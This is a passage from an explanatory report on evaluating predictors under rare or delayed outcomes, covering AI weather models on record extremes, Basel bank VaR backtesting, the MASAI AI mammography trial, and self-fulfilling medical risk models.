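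The temperature results support Wessel and colleagues. Two days ahead, with ERA5 as the reference, all four AI ensembles had better threshold-weighted scores than the physics-based ensemble, by 18–34% for heat records and 34–41% for cold records. At ten days, the advantage shrank to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. The advantage for heat grew as the threshold rose, reaching 55–62% at two standard deviations beyond the record. A ceiling in the AI models would have made it shrink, but only 28 cases in the whole year exceeded that threshold, and some came from the same heatwave.

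The AI ensembles did less well on wind. Two days ahead, three of the four beat the physics-based ensemble by 16–19% at the record threshold, but the fourth, a small version of GenCast, was 29% worse. Ten days ahead, at the two-standard-deviation threshold, only one of the four still beat the physics-based ensemble.

About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement over the physics-based ensemble at the heat-record threshold came from days when no record fell, because it assigned less probability to a record on those days. When a record did fall, the two scored about the same. Fewer false alarms are useful, but an overseer who wants to avoid missing the next deadly heatwave should ask for separate scores for days with and without records. For cold two standard deviations beyond the record, WeatherNext 2's improvement came from the events themselves, where its average penalty was about half the ensemble's.

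Van Velthoven and colleagues also show that the growing errors in the April study need not indicate a ceiling. Suppose a day is equally likely to reach 36, 38, 40, 42 or 44 degrees, and a model correctly forecasts the mean of 40. If an evaluator keeps only the days above 41, the outcomes average 43 and the forecast looks 3 degrees too low. If she keeps only those above 43, the same forecast looks 4 degrees too low. But on average this selection affects a single run of a physical model in the same way, so it can't by itself explain why HRES's errors grew so much less.

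### Two records of the same weather

Part of the explanation may be that the April study's main comparison measured the AI models' errors against ERA5 and HRES's errors against the HRES analysis. This is common practice and is meant to avoid penalizing a model for differences between the two records. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2020 on a coarser grid, with every combination of references. The table gives the root mean square errors, in degrees, for heat records forecast two days ahead.

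| Records chosen from | Errors measured against | HRES | GraphCast |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERA5 | ERA5 | 2.27 | 1.42 |
| ERA5 | HRES analysis | 0.87 | 1.40 |
| HRES analysis | ERA5 | 1.66 | 1.27 |
| HRES analysis | HRES analysis | 1.16 | 1.80 |

The first two rows use the same forecasts and the same days but have different winners. When each model is scored against its own reference on the ERA5 records, GraphCast gets 1.42 and HRES gets 0.87, so HRES appears to win easily. But HRES had a slightly easier target, since Zhang and colleagues report that the HRES analysis tended to be a little less extreme on the days when ERA5 had a record.

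Some evidence still supports the April findings. Zhang and colleagues also scored operational AI models against the HRES analysis, and HRES still performed better. For wind records, HRES had the smallest error under all four combinations in the repeat. That result isn't clear-cut either, because the AI models had smaller errors against ERA5 on days when both they and HRES predicted a wind record.

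The October results in favour of AI also depend on the reference dataset. In Wessel and colleagues' data for 2022, ERA5 contains 622,799 heat records and the HRES analysis 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. The HRES analysis has a grid of about 9 km and ERA5 about 31 km, so they differ most over mountains. When ERA5 was the reference, the AI ensembles lost most of their advantage on records, and the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score three days ahead. A model tends to score well against the dataset it was trained on. An older version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5, showed the opposite pattern in 2020, clearly winning against ERA5 and coming last against the HRES analysis.

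Thermometer readings are a better standard for scoring these forecasts, although both records incorporate them. At 5,778 weather stations, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10% better than the physics-based ensemble's at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours. But 50–52% of record temperatures at the stations were above every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based one. Some of these misses occur because a forecast for a whole grid square can't match a thermometer in one valley. Even so, a city that plans for the hottest member of the best ensemble, without local correction, could expect about half of its record temperatures to be higher.

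For heat, the evidence by December 2026 favours the AI ensembles and contradicts the general claim that AI models can't forecast beyond historical records. However, it covers a single year and an older version of the physics-based ensemble. Record heat is also a weaker test of forecasting truly new weather than the word "record" suggests, because a model trained on global data already had examples of 40 degrees from other places when London first reached it. For wind, Zhang and colleagues' advice to keep the physics-based models running still looks sound.

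### Setting the rules before the extremes arrive

An overseer can prevent much of this argument by choosing the threshold, the score and the reference before the test. Both October studies set their thresholds from past weather, separately for each place and month, so nobody could choose cases after seeing the outcomes. The period of past weather should run to the end of the training data of every model in the test. Instead of choosing a single score and reference, the overseer can commit in advance to reporting the results against more than one.

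She should ask the supplier what a single forecast number represents. If it is a mean, even a perfect forecast will predict too few extremes, and she should judge it by its squared error over all days. For warnings she needs probabilities, so she should ask for an ensemble or a full distribution.

Records are too rare in any one place to test a model, so evaluators pool them over the whole world. They cannot do this for events with no comparable past cases. Even for weather, pooled counts exaggerate the evidence because a single heatwave can set thousands of records. A heatwave 1,000 km across covers about 1,300 grid cells near the equator. If it breaks records in all of them twice a day for five days, it adds 13,000 to the total. About a dozen such heatwaves would produce all 162,751 heat records of 2020. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that one event can count many times, but their confidence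 bands treat the cells as independent. Wessel and colleagues did better by averaging over the globe for each date and then resampling blocks of five consecutive days, which keeps most of each heatwave together. Neither method can show how much the results would differ in another year.

Agreement between AI models can exaggerate the evidence in the same way. Zhang and colleagues found that three AI models' predictions of records were positively correlated, and concluded that the models tend to err on the same events, perhaps because they share training data. The correlation alone doesn't prove this, since any two skilful models will agree when both are right. But shared errors are a serious risk. If three models each miss half of all records independently, all three will miss an eighth of them. If their errors are identical, all three will miss half. Before treating a second AI model as a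 backup, an overseer should count how many of the first model's missed records the second one caught.

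## Bank risk models: a supervisor's rule for acting on a track record

Since 1996, bank supervisors have committed in advance to how they will respond when a model performs badly, which weather centres seldom do even though they grade their models carefully. A large bank uses its own model to estimate how much it could lose on its trading, and the estimate helps determine how much capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) the bank must hold. The supervisor knows much less about the model than the bank does, and the bank has a motive to understate its risks because capital is expensive. The supervisor therefore counts how often losses have exceeded the model's estimates and uses a published table to convert that count into a capital requirement.

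### Counting the bad days

The estimate is called value at risk, or VaR. A bank's one-day 99% VaR is the loss that it should exceed on only 1% of trading days:

$$\Pr(\text{loss}>\text{VaR})=0.01.$$

If the VaR is \$50 million, the bank should expect to lose more than that on two or three of the roughly 250 trading days in a year. Each such day is an exceedance, also called an exception or a breach.

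The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, introduced the test in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). The current version, in the Committee's *Internal models approach*, sorts models into the same three zones but calls the middle one amber instead of yellow. Under the older rule, the capital requirement was ten-day VaR times a multiplier that rose from 3 to 4 as exceedances accumulated (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, *The strategic under-reporting of bank risk*, 2017). The new multipliers are lower because they apply to expected shortfall, a different measure of risk. The last three columns give the chance of landing in each zone.

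| Zone | Exceedances in 250 days | Older multiplier | Current multiplier | True rate 1% | True rate 2% | True rate 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 89% | 44% | 13% |
| Yellow (amber) | 5–9 | 3.40–3.85 | 1.70–1.92 | 11% | 53% | 65% |
| Red | 10 or more | 4.00 | 2.00 | 0.03% | 3% | 22% |

In the red zone the multiplier rises automatically, and the supervisor may also ban the model. The bank has to explain every exceedance, and a day with missing data counts as one.

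The bank makes the count twice, once with its actual profits and losses and once with those it would have had if it had kept the previous evening's positions all day. The higher count decides the zone. The bank needs the second count because VaR describes a fixed portfolio, while traders buy and sell during the day and earn fees that can hide a loss.

Countries are adopting the new standard at different speeds. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) notes that Canada and Japan have implemented it, that EU banks must apply it from January 2027, and that the UK expects to apply the part on internal models from 2028. US agencies proposed their version in March 2026. The older multipliers still applied there in 2025, when six exceedances meant a multiplier of 3.5. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty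 after banks lose $631m* reports that the Federal Reserve raised JP Morgan's multiplier to 3.5. People familiar with the bank said the increase was automatic.

### False alarms and missed failures

If each day independently has a chance $p$ of an exceedance, the chance of exactly $k$ in 250 days is

$$\Pr(X=k)=\binom{250}{k}p^k(1-p)^{250-k}.$$

A correct model has $p=0.01$. Its chance of a year with no exceedances is $0.99^{250}$, or 8.1%, and its chance of four or fewer is 89.2%. The false alarm rate is the remaining 10.8%, so a bank with a perfect model should expect to leave the green zone about one year in nine. If the true rate is 2%, twice what it should be, the model still has a 43.9% chance of staying in the green zone.

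Moving the cut-off reduces one error but increases the other. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* shows that a cut-off of seven would reduce false alarms to 1.4% but pass 76% of the models with a 2% rate. The Committee concluded that no single cut-off was good enough and created the middle zone, where the supervisor raises the multiplier and should encourage the bank to provide more information about the model.

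A yellow result also deserves more suspicion when bad models are more common. Suppose that 80 of 100 banks have correct models and 20 have models with a true exceedance rate of 2%. About nine of the correct models and 11 of the bad ones will have five or more exceedances. If a supervisor banned every model outside the green zone, nearly half of the banned models would be correct.

A longer record lowers both error rates. Over 1,000 days, a cut-off of 15 exceedances gives a false alarm rate of about 8% and misses about 10% of the models with a 2% exceedance rate. But 1,000 trading days is four years, and much of that record would come from a model and a portfolio the bank no longer has.

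### Why the test stops at one day in a hundred

A large bank expects to have losses of the size that occurs on 1% of days. Supervisors would much rather know about losses that occur on 0.1% of days, or once in four years. Suppose a supervisor wants to tell a true rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2%, with a 5% chance of error in each direction. She needs about 15,700 trading days, or 63 years, of data. Over that period, she would expect about 16 exceedances if the model is correct and 31 if the true rate is 0.2%, so she would set the alarm at 23.

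For any rare event, an overseer needs about $16/p$ independent cases to tell a small rate $p$ from $2p$ with those error rates. Telling 1% from 2% takes around 1,600 days of data, more than six times as many as the Basel test uses. For a loss that comes once in 40 years, telling the rate from double that rate takes about 630 years. One year of data is almost no evidence about the rate of such rare losses. The chance of a year with no exceedances is 78% if the true daily rate is 0.1% and 61% if it is 0.2%.

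Pooling one year of data from 63 banks would produce the same number of days, but banks tend to have their bad days together, so the pooled days would provide far less evidence than 15,700 independent ones.

Counting exceedances also ignores the size of each loss. A bank whose loss exceeds its VaR by \$1 and a bank that loses half its capital in a day both record one exceedance. *Exceptions to the rule* argues from the 2008 financial crisis that exceedances cannot be used to predict bank failure or distress. The test also covers one-day losses, while the capital has to cover longer periods. The Basel Committee considered testing longer periods directly but decided this would probably not be meaningful, because a bank's positions change too much in that time.

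### The crisis of 2008

The binomial formula assumes that exceedances on different days are independent. A contributor to a *Panel Discussion* objected that the framework treats a year as 250 independent experiments, and this objection proved important.

O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, studied the daily records of five large US banks from the early 2000s through the financial crisis. Over the whole period, four of the five had exceedance rates statistically indistinguishable from 1%, but almost all of the exceedances came after June 2007. Begley and colleagues found the same pattern in a wider sample of large American, European and Canadian banks. A correct model should average 0.63 exceedances a quarter. The banks' overall average of 0.54 was close to that, but they averaged 0.09 in 2002–2006, 1.52 in 2007–2009 and 0.15 in 2010–2013.

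Suppose a model's exceedance rate is 0.1% in calm years and 9.1% in turbulent ones, and one year in ten is turbulent. Its long-run rate is exactly 1%. It will almost certainly stay in the green zone for nine years and then have about 23 exceedances in the tenth, so the supervisor learns of the problem during the crisis that the capital was meant for.

Most of the five US banks estimated VaR by applying market movements from the past one to five years to their current positions. When markets became volatile, years of calm data kept the estimates low. O'Brien and Szerszen compared the banks' models with a simple statistical model that used only each bank's past trading results and raised its estimate soon after large gains or losses. The simple model also had too many exceedances in the crisis, but it had fewer than the banks' models, and its exceedances did not cluster. The banks' failures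 were therefore partly avoidable, although the simple model could not have identified which of a bank's positions were dangerous.

### March 2020 and the suspended penalty

US banks had 207 exceedances in the first quarter of 2020, when the pandemic reached the markets, according to *US banks notch most VAR overshoots since pandemic*. Regulators largely disregarded them. The Bank of England's *Statement on VAR back-testing exceptions temporary approach* (2020) let banks offset the resulting increase in one capital requirement against another. The ECB (2020) cut one multiplier to make up for the rise in the other. EU lawmakers then let supervisors exclude, case by case, exceedances from 2020 and 2021 that did not result from flaws in the model, according to Better Regulation's *Article 500c Exclusion of overshootings from the calculation of the back-testing addend* (2020).

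Regulators had a good reason. If every bank needs more capital in the same week, many will sell assets to reduce their risk, and prices will fall further. A shock that hits every bank is also weak evidence that one bank's model is worse than another's. But reacting too slowly to a change in volatility, the fault that O'Brien and Szerszen found in banks' models for 2008, is arguably a deficiency in the model. Comparing each bank with its peers would not expose that fault if most of them used the same slow method, because they would all look normal.

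The relief also weakened the rule's main attraction, which is that everyone knows the consequences beforehand. Regulators could have preserved more of that predictability by writing the conditions for relief into the rule in advance. They did not always suspend the penalty. The tariff turmoil of April 2025 caused a smaller wave of exceedances, with 34 at US banks that quarter, and JP Morgan's multiplier went up. *November VAR breach keeps Barclays in amber zone* reports that five exceedances in 2025 left Barclays' model in the penalty band.

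### Padding and shaving the estimate

A bank can always pass the test by exaggerating its risk, though it must then hold more capital. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, examined 7,354 trading days at the six largest Canadian banks. Correct models would have produced about 74 exceedances, but they found two. They estimated that the banks overstated their risk by 19% to 79%. Avoiding penalties is a plausible motive, but the causes they name include extreme caution and not fully accounting for how gains in one business offset losses in another.

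Some of the apparent caution came from the profit figures. O'Brien and Szerszen point out that the US banks' daily results included fees and interest. VaR leaves these out, and including them in the results makes exceedances rarer. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that most banks validated their models on data contaminated by such income, and that this can lead supervisors to accept bad models. The current standard excludes fees and commissions from both counts.

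Understating risk is more dangerous than overstating it, and the multipliers do little to discourage it. Suppose that a bank's daily results follow a normal distribution and that it reports a VaR 12% too low, which raises its true exceedance rate to 2%. Under the older table, its multiplier would average 3.32, compared with 3.05 for an honest bank. But because it multiplies a smaller number, it holds on average only 2.93 times its true VaR, about 4% less capital than the honest bank. The Basel Committee chose the multipliers to bring an inaccurate model back up to the 99% standard, so a bank that gets caught has to make up roughly the missing capital but pays no fine on top. The main deterrents are closer scrutiny and the possibility of losing permission to use the model.

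Begley and colleagues tested whether banks respond to this incentive. When a bank's equity capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceedances in the following quarter, about twice the sample average. Raising capital is most expensive for such a bank, so it gains most from reporting a low VaR now and risking a penalty later. To check whether banks hurt by a crisis simply had the worst models, they also compared banks just inside the yellow zone with banks just inside the green one. The yellow-zone banks had already faced many of the consequences of leaving the green zone, so they had less to lose from more exceedances. They had nearly five times as many in the next quarter as the green-zone banks. Model quality is unlikely to change so sharply between four exceedances and five. This is good evidence of strategic behaviour, though it is indirect, and exceedances were so concentrated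 in 2007–2009 that the comparison probably depends heavily on those years.

### Expected shortfall

Because VaR ignores the size of the worst losses, the new standard bases capital on expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days. This measure accounts better for tail risk, according to the Federal Reserve (2026), but it is harder to check than VaR.

VaR has a proper score. Charge the bank 99 cents for every dollar by which the day's loss exceeds its estimate, and 1 cent for every dollar by which the loss falls short of it, and the bank does best on average by reporting the true 99% VaR. This would penalize padding as well as understatement. Expected shortfall has no such score, as a small example with the worst 10% of days demonstrates. Portfolio A loses 10 every day. Portfolio B loses 20 on 5% of days and nothing on the others. The average loss on the worst 10% of days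 is 10 for both. If a score rewarded the truth, a report of 10 would be best for A and best for B. It would then also be best for a bank that holds A or B each day on the toss of a coin, since that bank's average score is just the average of the two. But this bank loses 20 on 2.5% of days and 10 on another 50%, so its average over the worst 10% is 12.5. No score can therefore reward the truth in all three cases. (Scores do exist for VaR and expected shortfall reported together.)

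Scarce data cause as much trouble as the missing score. Only about six trading days a year fall in the worst 2.5%. If losses beyond the threshold exceed it by amounts that follow an exponential distribution, an estimate of the average excess from six days has a standard error of about 40% of that average. Real trading losses can be more erratic. O'Brien and Szerszen's own estimates of expected shortfall were reasonably close to the banks' average losses beyond VaR before 2007, but imprecise and too low during the crisis.

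Regulators therefore set capital by expected shortfall but still backtest VaR. They also test each trading desk separately. A desk loses the right to use its model if its losses exceed its 99% VaR more than 12 times in a year, or its 97.5% VaR more than 30 times. These limits are lenient. By the Committee's figures, a desk whose losses exceed its 99% VaR three times as often as they should has only a 4% chance of breaking the first limit in a given year.

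A further test, called profit and loss attribution, does not need rare events. Every day the bank compares the profit or loss implied by the risk model with the one calculated by the pricing systems its traders use. After 250 days, the desk is green if the two series have a rank correlation above 0.80 and their distributions differ by less than 0.09 at every point. The test can reveal that a model omits something important, such as a type of interest rate, but not that it estimates losses in a disaster correctly. The European Commission has made the test solely a monitoring tool until the end of 2029, because desks were failing it for reasons not necessarily linked to faults in their models. Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) reports that the US proposal would also delay the test's consequences for three years.

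### Using such a rule for AI predictors

The Basel rule's most useful idea for someone overseeing an AI predictor is to agree on the consequences before the results arrive. After a bad year, the developer will have a reason to call each failure exceptional, and an overseer who understands the system less well will find it hard to dispute those reasons. The rule also specifies that a failed model is replaced by a standard formula set by regulators, which is cruder and usually more expensive for the bank. A hospital or flood agency without a fallback will be tempted to keep using a predictor that has failed.

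The overseer should also publish the rule's error rates, as the Basel Committee does. A developer whose system gets a yellow result can then cite the 11% false alarm rate, and the public can see that a green result is weak evidence. The overseer should look for too few failures as well as too many, and check whether failures cluster.

Other parts of the Basel system depend on features specific to banking. A bank can use recorded market prices to calculate what it would have gained or lost yesterday if it had made no trades, but a doctor can't find out how a treated patient would have fared without treatment. Supervisors can also compensate for understated risk by requiring a bank to hold more capital, while a hospital can't hold a similar reserve against missed diagnoses.

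Most predictors are also scored less often than a bank's risk model. An overseer who sees 50 outcomes a year instead of 250 could check a stated 1% failure rate by raising the alarm at two failures. The false alarm rate would be about 9%, close to Basel's, but 74% of systems that fail twice as often as stated would pass.

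## Breast-cancer screening: outcomes that arrive years later or never

Unlike a bank, which learns every evening whether its losses exceeded its estimate, a breast-screening programme may not learn for two years that it missed a cancer, and it never learns about some of its mistakes. Swedish researchers had to judge an AI system under these conditions in the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Starting in April 2021, they randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported or ordinary screening. They published the main result in January 2026.

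### How the radiologists used the AI

In European screening programmes, two radiologists normally examine each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. If they see something suspicious, they recall the woman for further tests. Half of the women in the MASAI trial had this standard screening. For the other half, a commercial system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, which were about 7% of the total. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, which radiologists were supposed to look at only after reading the image themselves.

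The radiologists made every final decision and often overruled the software. They were instructed to recall the women with the highest 1% of scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of these women. The trial tested radiologists working with the software, so its results don't show how well the software would do alone.

The hospital's image archive automatically assigned each woman to a group after her mammogram, so neither she nor the person taking it could influence the choice. The radiologists did know which group they were reading. Only 0.2% of women opted out. Because the assignment was random, the two groups should have started with nearly the same number of cancers, including those nobody found. An overseer can therefore compare the groups without knowing whether each woman had cancer.

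### A one-sided record

When radiologists recall a woman, tests usually show within weeks whether she has cancer, and a pathologist confirms each cancer from a tissue sample. Nobody takes tissue samples from women who are not recalled, so doctors can only learn later which of them had cancer. Statisticians call this partial verification.

Suppose 1,000 women attend screening and ten of them have cancer. Radiologists recall 30 women, and tests find cancer in seven of them. Of the three missed cancers, one causes symptoms within a year and another within two. The third grows slowly, and the next screening finds it. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening detects.

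| When the overseer checks | Found at screening | Known misses | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a few weeks | 7 | 0 | 100% |
| After one year | 7 | 1 | 88% |
| After two years | 7 | 2 | 78% |
| With perfect knowledge | 7 | 3 | 70% |

The third missed cancer never counts against the first screening, and it counts as a success for the second. Unlike sensitivity, specificity (the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists correctly clear) hardly changes. It is 970 out of 993 after a few weeks and 967 out of 990 with perfect knowledge of who had cancer, or 97.7% both times. An overseer can therefore trust early figures on false alarms but should ignore those on sensitivity.

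MASAI's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, those diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one. These cancers generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening, and counting them gives a programme no credit for finding harmless tumours. But not every interval cancer results from a reading error. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the screening images of 46 women with interval cancers. They classed 17% as clear misses and saw no sign of cancer in 41%, even in hindsight. Random assignment deals with this problem too, because both groups should have about the same number of cancers that no reader could have found.

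### What the interim results could show

Lång, Josefsson and colleagues planned a safety check after 80,000 women had enrolled in the trial described in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. They could have stopped the trial if AI-supported screening was finding only three cancers per 1,000 women, compared with the usual five. That limit guarded only against a gross failure, since reaching it would have meant missing 40% of the cancers normally found. Screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.1 in the control group. The false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups, and radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group.

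An overseer could have concluded from this that replacing most second readings with AI had not caused a collapse in detection, but not that the women were better off. The total could have gone up because screening found more harmless tumours in the AI group, even while missing more dangerous ones.

Earlier technologies had also given reason for optimism. Lång and colleagues cite a study in which screening with an older kind of computer-aided detection found 34% more in situ cancers, without a similar increase in invasive ones. In situ cancers have not spread into the surrounding tissue and may never do so. Three-dimensional mammography also finds more cancers, but researchers have not convincingly shown that it reduces interval cancers. UW Medicine's *Mammography experts caution against assuming AI's benefit* reports that two screening experts saw troubling parallels between the rapid uptake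 of AI and that of the older software.

Lång and colleagues suggested that programmes short of radiologists could already consider using AI. This was reasonable for a programme that would otherwise have had to cut back its screening, but a well-staffed programme had good reason to wait.

The performance of AI-supported screening can also change as radiologists change how they use the software, even if the software stays the same. In the interim results, which covered the first 80,000 women, AI-supported screening found 20% more cancers than standard screening, but in the whole trial it found 29% more. Hernström and colleagues think the radiologists may have become used to the software and come to trust it more. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists could come to rely on AI too heavily once studies have shown it to be safe.

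### What only the wait could add

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the counts behind the sensitivity figures.

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
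| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval, 35% lower to 18% higher). The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the difference as 0.21 per 1,000 women, or about one fewer interval cancer per 4,800 women screened.

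The researchers had decided in advance that AI-supported screening would pass if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%, and it passed narrowly. An overseer can be fairly confident that the AI cut the number of readings by 44% without raising interval cancers by more than 20%. She can't yet conclude that it reduces them, although ecancer's report says it does. A trial would need over a million women to have a good chance of confirming a true reduction of 12%. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 compared with 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 compared with 59). These differences are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues present them only as descriptive results. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez points out that the trial did not evaluate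 long-term outcomes.

The improvement in sensitivity was statistically significant, but sensitivity rises whenever screening finds more cancers, even if finding them prevents nothing. If the AI group had had the same 93 interval cancers as the control group, its sensitivity would still have been 338/431, or 78.4%. About two-thirds of the gain therefore comes from the extra cancers found at screening.

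The software has also changed since the trial. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares version 1.7, which MASAI used, with version 2.1 on past Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share was 44.5%, down from 45.0%. A developer who looked only at the early outcomes would have seen a clear improvement, even though the new version was no better at flagging the cancers that radiologists had missed.

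MASAI's researchers are keeping the trial's mammograms so they can run new versions of the AI on them and compare the scores with known outcomes. This avoids another two-year wait, but it can't show how radiologists would have responded to the new scores.

### Cancers that would never have caused harm

Overdiagnosis is the discovery of a real cancer that would never have harmed the patient. The pathologist confirms the cancer, so the screening programme records a success rather than a false alarm. Because doctors then usually treat it, nobody can find out whether an individual woman's cancer would have harmed her if left untreated.

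Researchers can still estimate overdiagnosis by comparing groups. After two years, MASAI's AI group had 420 known cancers and the control group had 355. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about one time in 50. Either AI-supported screening found some cancers more than two years before they would have caused symptoms, or it found some that never would have. It found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared as interval cancers, so most of the extra ones can't be explained as cancers that would otherwise have appeared within the two years.

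Longer follow-up could distinguish between the two explanations. If the AI found cancers early, the control group's total should gradually catch up. If it found harmless ones, the gap should persist. But this works only if the control group continues to be screened without AI. If those women are later screened with AI, it will find harmless cancers in them too, and the gap will close under either explanation.

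The types of tumour provide some evidence in the meantime. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and most were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The lowest grade of in situ cancer, the kind most likely to be harmless, did not increase. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper from an expert panel, concludes that the extra detections suggest a benefit rather than overdiagnosis.

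That conclusion is plausible but premature, because both early detection and overdiagnosis would produce small tumours that haven't spread. The largest increase in invasive cancers was also in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. But the AI group had 16 triple-negative cancers, compared with six in the control group, and finding this aggressive type early probably does help.

Estimates of overdiagnosis in ordinary screening vary widely, even after decades of mammography. In Allegretto's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis not as prevalent as thought*, a team led by Marc Ryser puts it at about 15% of the cancers found by screening. A British study reported in Allegretto's *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening* puts it at 3.7%. Applied to the 338 cancers in MASAI's AI group, these rates would mean that about 51 or about 13 women were overdiagnosed. A critic in the New Statesman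 (2025) argues that screening overdiagnoses three women for every breast cancer death it prevents, and that AI could make matters worse. More accurate software cannot settle this dispute, because it is about what would have happened without treatment.

### When doctors act on a forecast

Screening software looks for a tumour that is already there. Many other medical models predict something that doctors can still change, such as a death or a heart attack. Doctors who act on such a forecast alter the outcome that evaluators would have used to grade it.

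*The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes a well-known example, a model built to predict which pneumonia patients would die so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. The model rated patients with asthma as low risk. They had done well in the past, but only because hospitals had often given them intensive care, so the forecasts were accurate only as long as doctors didn't use them to send these patients home. QRISK3, which British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe cholesterol-lowering statins, has a milder form of the problem. Some people in the data used to build it started taking statins during the follow-up, so a low score doesn't guarantee a low risk without treatment.

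*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model's track record can hide such harm. In the paper's main example, a hospital wants to spare some dying cancer patients the side effects of radiotherapy, so it uses a model to predict survival and treats only the patients expected to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook, so they lose the treatment. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is withholding it from the patients who would benefit.

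In an invented example, a hospital has 100 patients with slow tumours and 100 with fast ones. Sixty of those with slow tumours would survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. Forty of those with fast tumours would survive that long with it, and 20 without it. The hospital has always given everyone radiotherapy, so a model trained on its records forecasts a 60% chance of survival for slow tumours and 40% for fast ones. The hospital then treats only patients whose forecast is above 50%.

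Medical researchers often grade such a model by its AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the probability that the model gave a randomly chosen survivor a higher forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| | Everyone treated | Model in use | Model retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors, slow tumours | 60 | 60 | 60 |
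| Survivors, fast tumours | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Forecast for fast tumours | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Both scores improve even though twenty more patients die, because the model predicted that patients with fast tumours would do worse and the hospital's decision made them do worse still. A calibration check would catch the problem at first, because the model forecasts 40% survival for fast tumours and only 20% survive. But the usual remedy for poor calibration is to retrain the model on recent data. The retrained model is perfectly calibrated, has the best Brier score of all, and leads to the same harmful policy.

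Conversely, a useful model can score worse because doctors act on its forecasts. Suppose 100 people have a 30% risk of a heart attack and another 100 have a 10% risk. Doctors treat everyone whose forecast is above 20%, which halves the first group's risk. This prevents 15 heart attacks but lowers the model's AUC from 0.66 to 0.56, because the two groups now have more similar outcomes. If an overseer then withdrew the model for poor performance, those heart attacks would no longer be prevented.

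Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model can stay calibrated after doctors start using it only if it changed no treatments or the changes made no difference. Although lasting calibration is a good sign in weather forecasting, it means that a model meant to guide treatment has not been useful for that purpose. Their proofs cover a simple case, with two kinds of patient and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one, but the mechanism doesn't depend on anything unusual about the treatment.

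### Trials and withheld forecasts

MASAI avoided the problem by comparing outcomes for women screened in two different ways, instead of relying on the accuracy of the risk scores. For models that guide treatment, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which only some doctors, chosen at random, have access to the model. In the radiotherapy example, 50% of patients would survive under doctors without the model and 40% under doctors with it. The trial would reveal this harm even though the model's AUC and Brier score had improved.

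A trial compares averages, so it can't show which individual patients the model helped. Van Geloven and colleagues note that researchers can use trials of the treatments themselves to forecast a patient's risk with and without treatment, but these trials are often small and exclude many kinds of patient.

Overseers also need a way to update a model after doctors have begun to act on its scores. In the heart example, a model retrained on recent patients would put the treated group's risk at 15%, below the 20% threshold, so doctors would stop treating that group and its risk would return to 30%. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes withholding the score from part of the population. Those people's outcomes show the risk when doctors don't act on the score, so the developer can retrain the model on them alone.

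If a clinic withholds a useful score from 100 people in the high-risk group, and their doctors don't otherwise treat them, it should expect 15 more heart attacks. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues calculate the group size that best balances this harm against the benefit of a better model for everyone else. Their calculation doesn't show whether it is fair to impose the harm on the people whose scores are withheld. A randomised trial is easier to defend when nobody yet knows whether the model helps. Once a trial has shown a clear benefit, it is hard to justify withholding the score from anyone who hasn't agreed to it.

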